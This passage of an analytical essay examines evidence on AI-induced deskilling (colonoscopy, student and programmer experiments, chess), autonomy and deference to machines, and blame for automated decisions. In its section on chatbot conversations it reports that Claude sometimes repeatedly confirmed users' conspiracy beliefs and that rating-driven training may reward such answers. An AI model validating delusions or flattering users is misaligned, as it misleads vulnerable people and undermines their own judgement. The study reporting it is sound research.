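Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be chance. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes around the same time. An important one came on 1 January 2022, weeks after the centres installed the system, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

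In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. But the workload figures count only diagnostic examinations. The doctors had presumably stopped doing screening examinations, so their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic ones did.

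A change in the patients is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The doctors found them in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. Age alone can't explain the result, because the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, and the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Detection was still lower after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether the patient had alarm symptoms. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before AI was introduced and 40% afterwards.

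The days with AI give a further reason for doubt. Detection on those days was 25.3%, when it should have at least matched the earlier 28.4%. In randomised trials, such systems have raised detection by about eight percentage points. The shortfall could be chance. If it was real, either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. Having fewer adenomas to find would also explain part of the fall on days without AI.

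The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. About two thirds of the missing detections therefore came from five people who had started well above the average. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge when discussing the centres that had done best beforehand. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any extra misses were probably less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for a firm conclusion.

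If the fall was real, it affects how doctors should read trials of AI. In many trials, doctors who regularly use the system perform colonoscopies with and without it, and the results are compared. In the Polish centres, colonoscopies with AI did 2.9 points better than unassisted ones in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than unassisted ones before AI was introduced. A trial that started after the doctors had grown used to AI would have shown it improving results.

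### Lost skill or lapsed effort

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, and Osmani thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes around the screen less when AI was also looking for polyps. In another experiment, people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected the computer to help. Someone who has learned to wait for the machine to mark something may keep waiting when the machine is not in use.

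One way to tell a lapse from a loss of skill is to remove the machine permanently. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, with 13 Norwegian endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
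|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. (The less experienced group's apparent gain disappears after adjusting for differences between patients.) Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off once doctors stop using AI.

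That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial is weaker evidence against lasting loss than it looks. AI did not help the experienced doctors, and some of them may have disliked it and paid it little attention, in which case they would not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The margin of error for the change in the experienced doctors' unassisted rate runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some deskilling, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

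A longer Japanese study had a similar result to the Norwegian one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. They may have learned from the AI, or just from three more years of practice.

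Doctors can also use the attention that a machine frees for other tasks. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who trusts AI to spot polyps might spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that practising a task less is not harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the machine is absent or misleading.

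Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that AI also distracts doctors with trivial growths. They noticed that the Japanese doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough for doctors to see without AI, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that nobody measured. This explanation seems more likely, but such differences also mean that a study of this type can't settle much in either direction.

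The evidence for lasting skill loss among doctors is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe that study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

Aviation is the older case. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration was worried enough to recommend that pilots limit their use of autopilot. Pilots may be more likely to lose their skills than the Polish doctors, who still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided. A pilot who leaves nearly all the flying to the autopilot gets little practice, and may need the skill suddenly when the autopilot fails.

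### Students who practised with a chatbot

Experiments can test how machines affect learning more easily than whether they wear away existing skills, because researchers can teach people something new and choose at random who gets to use a machine. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school.

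In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with their notes and textbook, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version of it. The tutor's prompt included the correct solutions, the mistakes teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

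| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot raised practice scores by almost half, but students who had used it scored 5.4 points (17%) lower in the exam than those who had only their books. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores. A good score with a machine's help is therefore almost no guide to what the student has learned.

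Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students learned less mainly because they let the chatbot do the work, rather than because it taught them wrong methods. According to their 2024 draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the message students sent most often was "What is the answer?". When the researchers put that question to the chatbot ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Students did much worse in practice on problems where its reasoning was often wrong, but the errors made no clear difference to how much the chatbot hurt them in the exam.

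It is less clear why the tutor avoided the harm, because it differed from the chatbot both in giving hints and in having the correct solutions. The trial also did not test lasting knowledge, since each exam came straight after the practice. A student who copied answers during practice might have caught up later while revising.

The students might not have known that they needed to use the machine differently. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

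### Programmers learning a new library

Adults at work have more reason than schoolchildren to understand what they produce, because they may have to fix it later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Most had programmed for at least seven years, but none had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

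The programmers with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, and those without it scored about 15 percentage points higher (4.15 points out of 27). Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% and 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves, which is probably how they learned.

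People working without AI took only about two minutes longer on average, and that difference could be chance. Four of the 26 ran out of time, however, while everyone with AI finished both tasks. Some people with AI spent so long writing questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total, that they lost the time it saved them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

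| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
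| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Twelve people handed their thinking to the assistant in some way, which is close to cognitive surrender, and they scored about 33% on average. The twelve who used it to understand the library averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The two highest scorers had the assistant write the code, as the lowest-effort users did, but then asked it questions about the code.

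Nobody assigned participants to these groups, so we can't conclude that AI does no harm to people who ask good questions. People who ask about concepts may already be better or keener learners. If so, they should be compared with the better half of the programmers without AI, who must also have scored above their group's average. The people who asked about concepts might have learned even more without the assistant. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using it.

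The experiment also covered one hour with one library, and the researchers told participants to finish as fast as they could. Someone who expects to use Trio for years might take more care. On the other hand, the assistant was an old-fashioned chatbot. Programmers need to ask fewer questions when they use newer coding agents, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to learn even less. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) has since reported that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

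Machines don't always hinder trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained without it. The study reviewed past records of only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the difference. But the result makes sense if the AI's marks on the screen teach beginners what subtle polyps look like.

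### Why chess players kept improving

Heavy use of a superior machine does not always wear skills away. Chess players have had strong engines for longer than almost any other profession has had strong AI. Bilalić and colleagues found that the decisions of elite players improved steadily over four decades, while engines went from beatable opponents to far better players than any human.

The steady rise over 40 years doesn't prove that engines improved play, since it could also come from better coaching, larger collections of past games or tougher competition. Elite players are also, by definition, the ones who kept working, so their improvement is weak evidence about a casual player who asks an engine for every move. But the finding rules out the simplest worry, that contact with a better machine is enough to make experts worse.

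The likely reason is that serious players practise with engines but must find good moves unaided in tournaments, where engines are forbidden. When practising, a player chooses a move, then checks it with the engine and sees exactly what was wrong with it. Such quick and accurate feedback was once available only from a strong coach, if at all. A player who sees the engine's move first makes no attempt for the feedback to correct.

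The chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues illustrates that the same engine can be used both ways. Players who had just been given the best move then made more mistakes and took longer to decide. They had probably followed the advice without working out the plan behind it, and then had to continue a plan they hadn't made. A single game is too short for their skills to have worn away.

Few workplaces resemble a chess player's training. The AI marks a polyp while the doctor is still looking, or writes code before the programmer has tried, and neither person is required to work without help later. Employers could copy the useful features of chess training by asking people to attempt a task before they see the AI's answer, but this slows them down and may not improve their immediate decisions.

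### Does the loss matter?

People have let many skills lapse without regret. Few office workers can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone thinks they should give up calculators to stay in practice. One view is that a skill is worth keeping only while it improves results. Allan Tucker, an AI researcher at Brunel University of London, put this bluntly when commenting on the Polish study for Science Media Centre: "who cares if more cancer is identified".

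This position is stronger than its critics usually admit, because the more accurate a machine is, the less a person can add by catching its errors. Suppose a reviewer of yes/no decisions used to catch 60% of a machine's errors and now catches 20%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the decline means 20 fewer correct decisions in every 1,000. If it is right 99% of the time, the decline means four fewer. And if the reviewer had been overruling more right answers than wrong ones, as many people do, the reviewer and machine together might become more accurate when the reviewer stops trying.

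Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire pointed out in the same set of comments that a machine can also be unavailable because of a cyberattack or a failed computer system. Suppose that happens in one case in 100, and that a doctor's unaided accuracy has dropped from 85% to 70%. The lost skill then leads, on average, to 1.5 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 cases. A hospital might reasonably accept that in exchange for better results whenever the machine is working, but an airline can't, because a single failure may kill everyone on board.

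Keeping the skill also matters because somebody has to establish that the machine is right 99% of the time, and notice when it no longer is. The researchers in the X-ray and used-car experiments needed human experts to check accuracy. A hospital whose doctors could no longer read an X-ray unaided would struggle to notice if a software update had made its system worse. Tucker raises a similar concern, that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it properly.

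Shen and Tamkin apply the argument to programming. People who review AI-written code need to see when it is wrong and understand why, and the AI users fell furthest behind on questions that tested this. The programmers who learned to find errors did so largely by making and fixing their own. So even if checking code is a separate skill that employers could teach directly, those who want good checkers may have to let them write some code themselves first.

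A profession could let most of its members rely on machines, as long as enough of them could still test the machines and teach the next generation. But today's experts acquired their ability by doing work that novices now hand over to machines. Novices also tend to gain the most productivity from AI, as Shen and Tamkin note in their review of earlier studies, so employers have the strongest reason to give it to the people with the most left to learn. Employers could each act sensibly and still leave the profession short of experts in 20 years.

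For this reason, people failing to learn skills is a more serious threat than experts losing theirs. There is also better evidence for it, from randomised experiments, though these were short.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals separately record doctors' performance with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with AI off. If AI helps, patients examined during that practice get worse care for the sake of future patients. Van de Sande and colleagues would also allow practice on simulators, which avoids that problem. But a simulator can preserve the skill only if it includes the rare and awkward cases where the skill is needed.

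### The evidence that would decide it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Because some doctors would be using AI while others weren't, a change like the suspension of Poland's screening programme would affect both groups equally. To separate lost skill from reduced effort, the trial should continue for some months after the AI is removed. Doctors who had only stopped trying should recover almost at once, while those who had lost the skill would need practice.

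Such a trial would have to be large. A researcher would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that one doctor's rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital will therefore struggle to tell from ordinary records whether a particular doctor is getting worse, and may have to rely on standard test cases.

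A decisive study of learning would follow trainees for years, randomly assigning some to use AI from the start and others to use it only after reaching a set standard without it. It should measure two things that most studies leave out. The first is how many planted machine errors trainees catch, because oversight depends on this and tests of unaided work measure it only indirectly. The second is how quickly those who fell behind can catch up. If a month of training closed the gap, employers could let the skill lapse and restore it when needed, but if it took years, they would have to decide whether to keep it long before they knew if they would need it.

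## Is a person who defers still deciding? Autonomy and judgement

Even if a month of training could restore any lost skill, someone might still object that a person who follows a machine every day no longer really decides anything. Whether that's true depends on what it means to decide for oneself.

The value at stake is autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, free of outside manipulation and distortion. "One's own" can mean either that people act on their own values or that they reach conclusions by their own reasoning.

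Deferring can help a person live as they want while weakening their ability to reason for themselves. Suppose a woman with diabetes wants to stay well enough to climb mountains, and lets an app calculate every dose of insulin. Her blood sugar is steadier than when she calculated the doses herself, so she can spend more of her life as she wants to. But she thinks about her condition less, and after a few years she can't explain why a dose is right. Someone who refuses all advice may reason independently but end up with a life they never wanted.

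### Raz's defence of following others

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that following someone else can be a use of one's own judgement. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how a person could ever be justified in subjecting their will to another's, and answers that authority must serve the people who follow it.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions on authority. People must act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't. The authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. Acting well on those reasons must also be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself.

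Raz was mainly concerned with authorities such as governments, whose directives are reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts these with authorities such as a doctor making a diagnosis, whose judgement is a reason to believe something. Most machine recommendations are closer to the doctor's, since they create no duty to obey. Raz's argument still applies to them, because a person can ask whether following any adviser would help them act on their own reasons.

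Suppose a driver with regular hospital appointments arrives on time for 75 out of 100 when she picks the route and for 90 out of 100 when she follows a navigation app. She wanted to be on time before she had the app, and following it helps her do so more often.

Raz also held that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The app has already taken distance into account, so if the driver rejects its route because another looks shorter, she is counting distance twice. (The radiologists in the X-ray experiment double-counted evidence in a similar way.) If she follows the app only when she agrees with it, she'll be late as often as before.

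In Raz's theory, a directive replaces only the reasons within its scope. A driver who sees floodwater across the road should therefore ignore a navigation app that has no data on the flood. The same applies to Meehl's broken leg, and to other cases where a person has information the algorithm lacks.

On this account the driver is still deciding, because her own judgement tells her to follow the app, just as it might tell her to keep a promise. She now reasons about what to trust rather than about routes. If she made that judgement once, years ago, and would never notice that the app had got worse, she is independent only in a very thin sense. The defence works best for people who would stop deferring if they had good reason to.

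### Testing the conditions

Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority must be knowable to the people under it. Kirby argues that Raz needs this requirement to count following an authority as relying on one's own judgement. For example, someone who obeys a good ruler only out of fear may do everything they have reason to do without judging that the ruler deserves obedience. Kirby also finds passages where Raz seems to drop the requirement, and Placani (2021) doubts that people can satisfy it.

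Whether people can judge that a machine is worth deferring to depends on the feedback they get. A driver who follows a navigation app soon learns whether she was late, but a hiring manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Someone has to keep a reliable record of an adviser's results, though the people who rely on it needn't be able to check its reasoning, just as airline passengers needn't know how to fly. A person who accepts a good machine's answers out of laziness still benefits from them, but hasn't made the judgement that Raz's defence relies on.

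An accurate adviser can also fail to track the user's reasons. Suppose a patient with throat cancer can have surgery, with an 80% chance of surviving five years, or radiotherapy, with a 70% chance. Three in ten survivors of surgery lose their voice, and nobody loses it after radiotherapy. Count survival with a voice as 1, death as 0 and survival without a voice as v, which depends on how much the patient values speaking. Then:

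value of surgery = 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.56 + 0.24v

value of radiotherapy = 0.70

Surgery is better only if v is above about 0.58. A singer who puts v at 0.4 should choose radiotherapy, while someone who would hardly miss talking should have the operation. A system that maximises survival would recommend surgery to both. It could be right about every probability and still give the singer bad advice. The remedy is to ask patients for v and let the system calculate which treatment is better, so that patients still judge what their voice is worth to them. This is hard because few people know how they would feel about losing their voice.

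Raz's remaining condition excludes matters where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. Kirby explains that, for Raz, people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. If a program could pick a more compatible spouse than you could, you might still have good reason to choose your own, because part of a marriage's value comes from having chosen it. Hardly anyone feels that way about choosing a pension fund. Raz treats this kind of autonomy as one reason among others, so a large enough difference in results could outweigh it. People will also differ over which decisions they want to make themselves; some drivers, for example, enjoy finding their own way.

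Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. You might do better by following my financial advice, but that doesn't give me a right to your obedience. The objection barely weakens the case for following advice voluntarily. It matters more when an employer or a government turns a machine's recommendation into an order, because the machine's accuracy alone doesn't give them the right to demand obedience.

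### Moral questions

Many philosophers would readily defer to a doctor but are uneasy about deferring on right and wrong. In a 2009 paper, Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who realises that eating meat raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding because she doesn't grasp why it is wrong well enough to explain it and work out what follows in new cases. Hills argues that without this understanding, Eleanor can do the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right.

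It is also much harder to know whether an adviser's judgement is better than one's own on moral questions. We can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but there is no similar record for verdicts on whether to break a promise. A user can check whether a chatbot gives sensible answers in clear cases, but that reveals little about the hard cases, where people most want help.

The best reply comes from David Enoch, who defended moral deference in 2014. When our decisions affect others, insisting on our own judgement can put them at greater risk. Suppose you would wrong someone in 30 decisions out of 100, and a more reliable adviser would do so in ten. If you rely on yourself, 20 more people are wronged so that you can act from your own understanding, and they could fairly complain. Enoch's argument seems stronger for a single decision with a lot at stake for someone else, provided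 you can identify the better adviser. Hills has the better case about how to live in general, since nobody can ask for advice about every remark they make. People can also defer first and ask for the reasons afterwards, as the most successful programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did with code.

In a 2015 paper, Shannon Vallor follows Aristotle in thinking that people acquire moral skills through practice, for example by learning to recognise what a frightened patient needs. Vallor is concerned that, over time, people will have fewer chances to develop these skills if robots take over caring or automated weapons take over decisions in war. Vallor calls the result moral deskilling.

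Vallor grants that technology could also improve moral skills. A nurse who no longer has to fill in forms or lift patients may have more time to listen to them. The evidence on lost skills concerns technical tasks, and it is stronger for learners than for experts. If moral skills work the same way, the greater worry is for people still learning them, such as teenagers who have a chatbot write their apologies.

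In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that good results alone do not make a public decision legitimate. The people it affects must also be able to understand how officials reach it and take part in the process, and complex algorithms can make this impossible. A defendant who goes to jail because of an algorithm's score may be unable to contest the score if neither the defendant nor the judge can follow how the system produced it.

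One reply is that human decisions are often just as opaque. Unrelated cases swayed the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, and defendants could contest a published points system more easily than a judge's mood. This reply works for simple formulas, but with a model that nobody can follow, a court would have to let defendants appeal to a person who is free to reach a different decision and must give reasons for it. The appeal protects defendants only if that person doesn't also defer to the score.

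### What people hand over to a chatbot

People now ask AI systems about their private lives too. About 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude involved requests for personal guidance, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) investigated when such conversations might undermine a person's autonomy. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

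They call people disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. This is close to autonomy in the first sense. By this definition, deferring is not disempowering in itself, nor is forgetting how to navigate by the stars because you have GPS. Someone who asked Claude about everything would not count as disempowered, however little they thought for themselves, as long as the answers were always true and suited their values.

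The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that let them study patterns without reading the conversations. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It also checked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret.

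| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | User systematically hands over moral judgement | Between the other two rates | None found |
| Actions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 0.017% | 0.018% |

The severe rates are about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs and, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, one in 6,000 for actions. The last column also includes cases that began with only moderate potential. Moderate or severe potential was present in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

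In some of the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, people sent messages Claude had drafted to romantic partners or relatives, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". They had asked for the drafts and chosen to send them, but the messages didn't express what they valued.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their value judgements or actions had been distorted, partly because the signs of this often included regret. Training a model to maximise such ratings might therefore encourage some kinds of disempowerment. When the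 researchers tested a scoring model of the type used to train Claude, it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

Some users may have been right to give high ratings, if they received good advice on a decision they sincerely wanted to hand over. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

The study can't show how often Claude disempowers people. It mostly measured potential, because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values or what they did next. Someone who followed bad advice and never came back to complain would leave no sign of harm, so the figures for actual distortion could be too low. The rates for potential could be too high, because severe cases are so uncommon that even rare rating errors could inflate them. If the model that rated the conversations wrongly labelled just one harmless conversation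 in 2,000 as severe, that would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers report that more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

They also looked at single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether someone gradually came to depend on the system. The results may not apply to other chatbots. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research* that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. A better study would follow the same people for months and ask them, well after each decision, whether they still thought of it as theirs.

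### Delegating a task and giving up authority

In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over how much authority people should hand to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Their reasoning, which resembles the deference view, is that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same would apply wherever AI could prevent disasters better than any person.

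Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, which is very close to Raz's point about deciding for oneself. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke in favor of human control.

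Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called the first "a terrible idea" and said his view of the second was mixed. *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that he said people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

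Delegating a task is different from giving up authority. A passenger in a self-driving car has delegated a task, because they choose the destination and can go back to driving. People give up authority when the machine also chooses the goals, or when they can no longer overrule it or take the job back. Giving up authority over a whole society goes further, because it binds people who never agreed. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues that sound outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. If that is right, better results wouldn't be enough to justify giving up authority over a society.

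Some "life-critical" decisions are tasks, while others also require value judgements. Emergency braking is a task because nearly everyone agrees on what it should achieve. Deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed also requires a judgement about whose claim is stronger. A hospital could delegate the prediction of who would survive, but if it also let the machine decide how to weigh a young patient's remaining years against an older patient's greater need, it would be delegating policy. To keep authority over policy, people would have to set the weights themselves and be able to change them.

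Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that replacing people with machines is itself undemocratic, because nobody voted for it. A company could automate one task after another and transform a society that had no say, all without claiming to govern. Amodei partly allows for this. He accepts that some deployments may need to slow down or stop while people adapt to job losses, and that AI may need limits on building its own successors.

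Delegation can also turn into a loss of authority without anyone deciding it should. Suppose a city lets a machine assess benefit claims, and the council keeps the legal power to switch it off. Ten years later, the experienced assessors have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The council can still vote to take the work back but would have no one to do it.

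## Is it wrong to treat people as inputs to automated systems?

A government that lets a machine assess benefit claims can still have a person sign the result. Nevada planned such a system for disputed unemployment claims, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human referee would review and sign the recommendation. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. If a referee disagreed and revised the document, the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

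The referee and the claimant could both object to this. The referee might feel like a component that supplies a signature, especially since disagreeing triggers an investigation and agreeing does not. The claimant might feel that the state processed her data without anyone considering her case. These complaints rest on different facts and need different remedies, though people often describe both as matters of dignity.

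### What the Kantian objection condemns

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". This can't forbid all use of other people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, a passenger uses a bus driver to get across town, and waiters use customers to earn tips. What the principle forbids depends on the word "merely", and philosophers disagree about what that word means.

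Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, interprets Kant as saying that you use someone merely as a means if you use them for your own ends without committing, as a matter of principle, to do so only if they genuinely consent to being used in that particular way. Consent doesn't count if it rests on deception or if the person lacks relevant information. In one of Kant's examples, an employer may use a servant's labour because the servant has agreed to it and can end the contract.

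On this reading, ordinary employment is acceptable, and so is much work directed by machines. Suppose a warehouse tells a new worker that software will choose every item she picks and time every task, and she takes the job. Her employer uses her no more objectionably than the employer in Kant's example uses the servant. It would wrong her if it concealed the timing software, or later raised the pace well beyond what she agreed to without asking her.

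Kleingeld's test also depends on how the employer reasons. Under this test, an employer who would force people to work if the law allowed it uses even willing workers merely as means. The encyclopedia describes a case from Derek Parfit that casts doubt on this demanding standard. A gangster regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee and would treat her in whatever way suited him, but he pays for his coffee. Despite his ugly attitude, he doesn't seem to wrong her by buying it.

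Consent can also be too weak a standard. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and nobody threatens her, but most people would say he exploits her. Kleingeld can condemn this case because a slave owner stops asking for consent. It is harder to condemn the milder case of a driver who accepts harsh terms because there is no other work nearby. If that driver has a complaint, it is about exploitation, which more disclosure won't fix.

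Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy*, criticize ride-hailing and food delivery on different grounds. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. If a platform can close a courier's account at any time without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, the courier is dominated even in a year when the platform treats them well. This explains better than the Kantian objection why a worker who consented to everything might still want a right of appeal.

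### Taking the blame for a machine

A person who signs off a machine's decisions may be blamed when the system goes wrong, even if they barely control it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from a different tank, concluded there was too much, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse by overriding an automatic system that had responded correctly. But the plant's designers had given them misleading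 information, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The rules can also place blame on the operator before any accident happens. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the software controls. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control, killing all 228 people on board. Elish argues that if an accident arises from the handover between software and pilot, only the pilot can be at fault under the certification standard.

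Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Investigators had already spent months tracing the fault when the story became public, and the operators could not have seen that anything was wrong.

A harder case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

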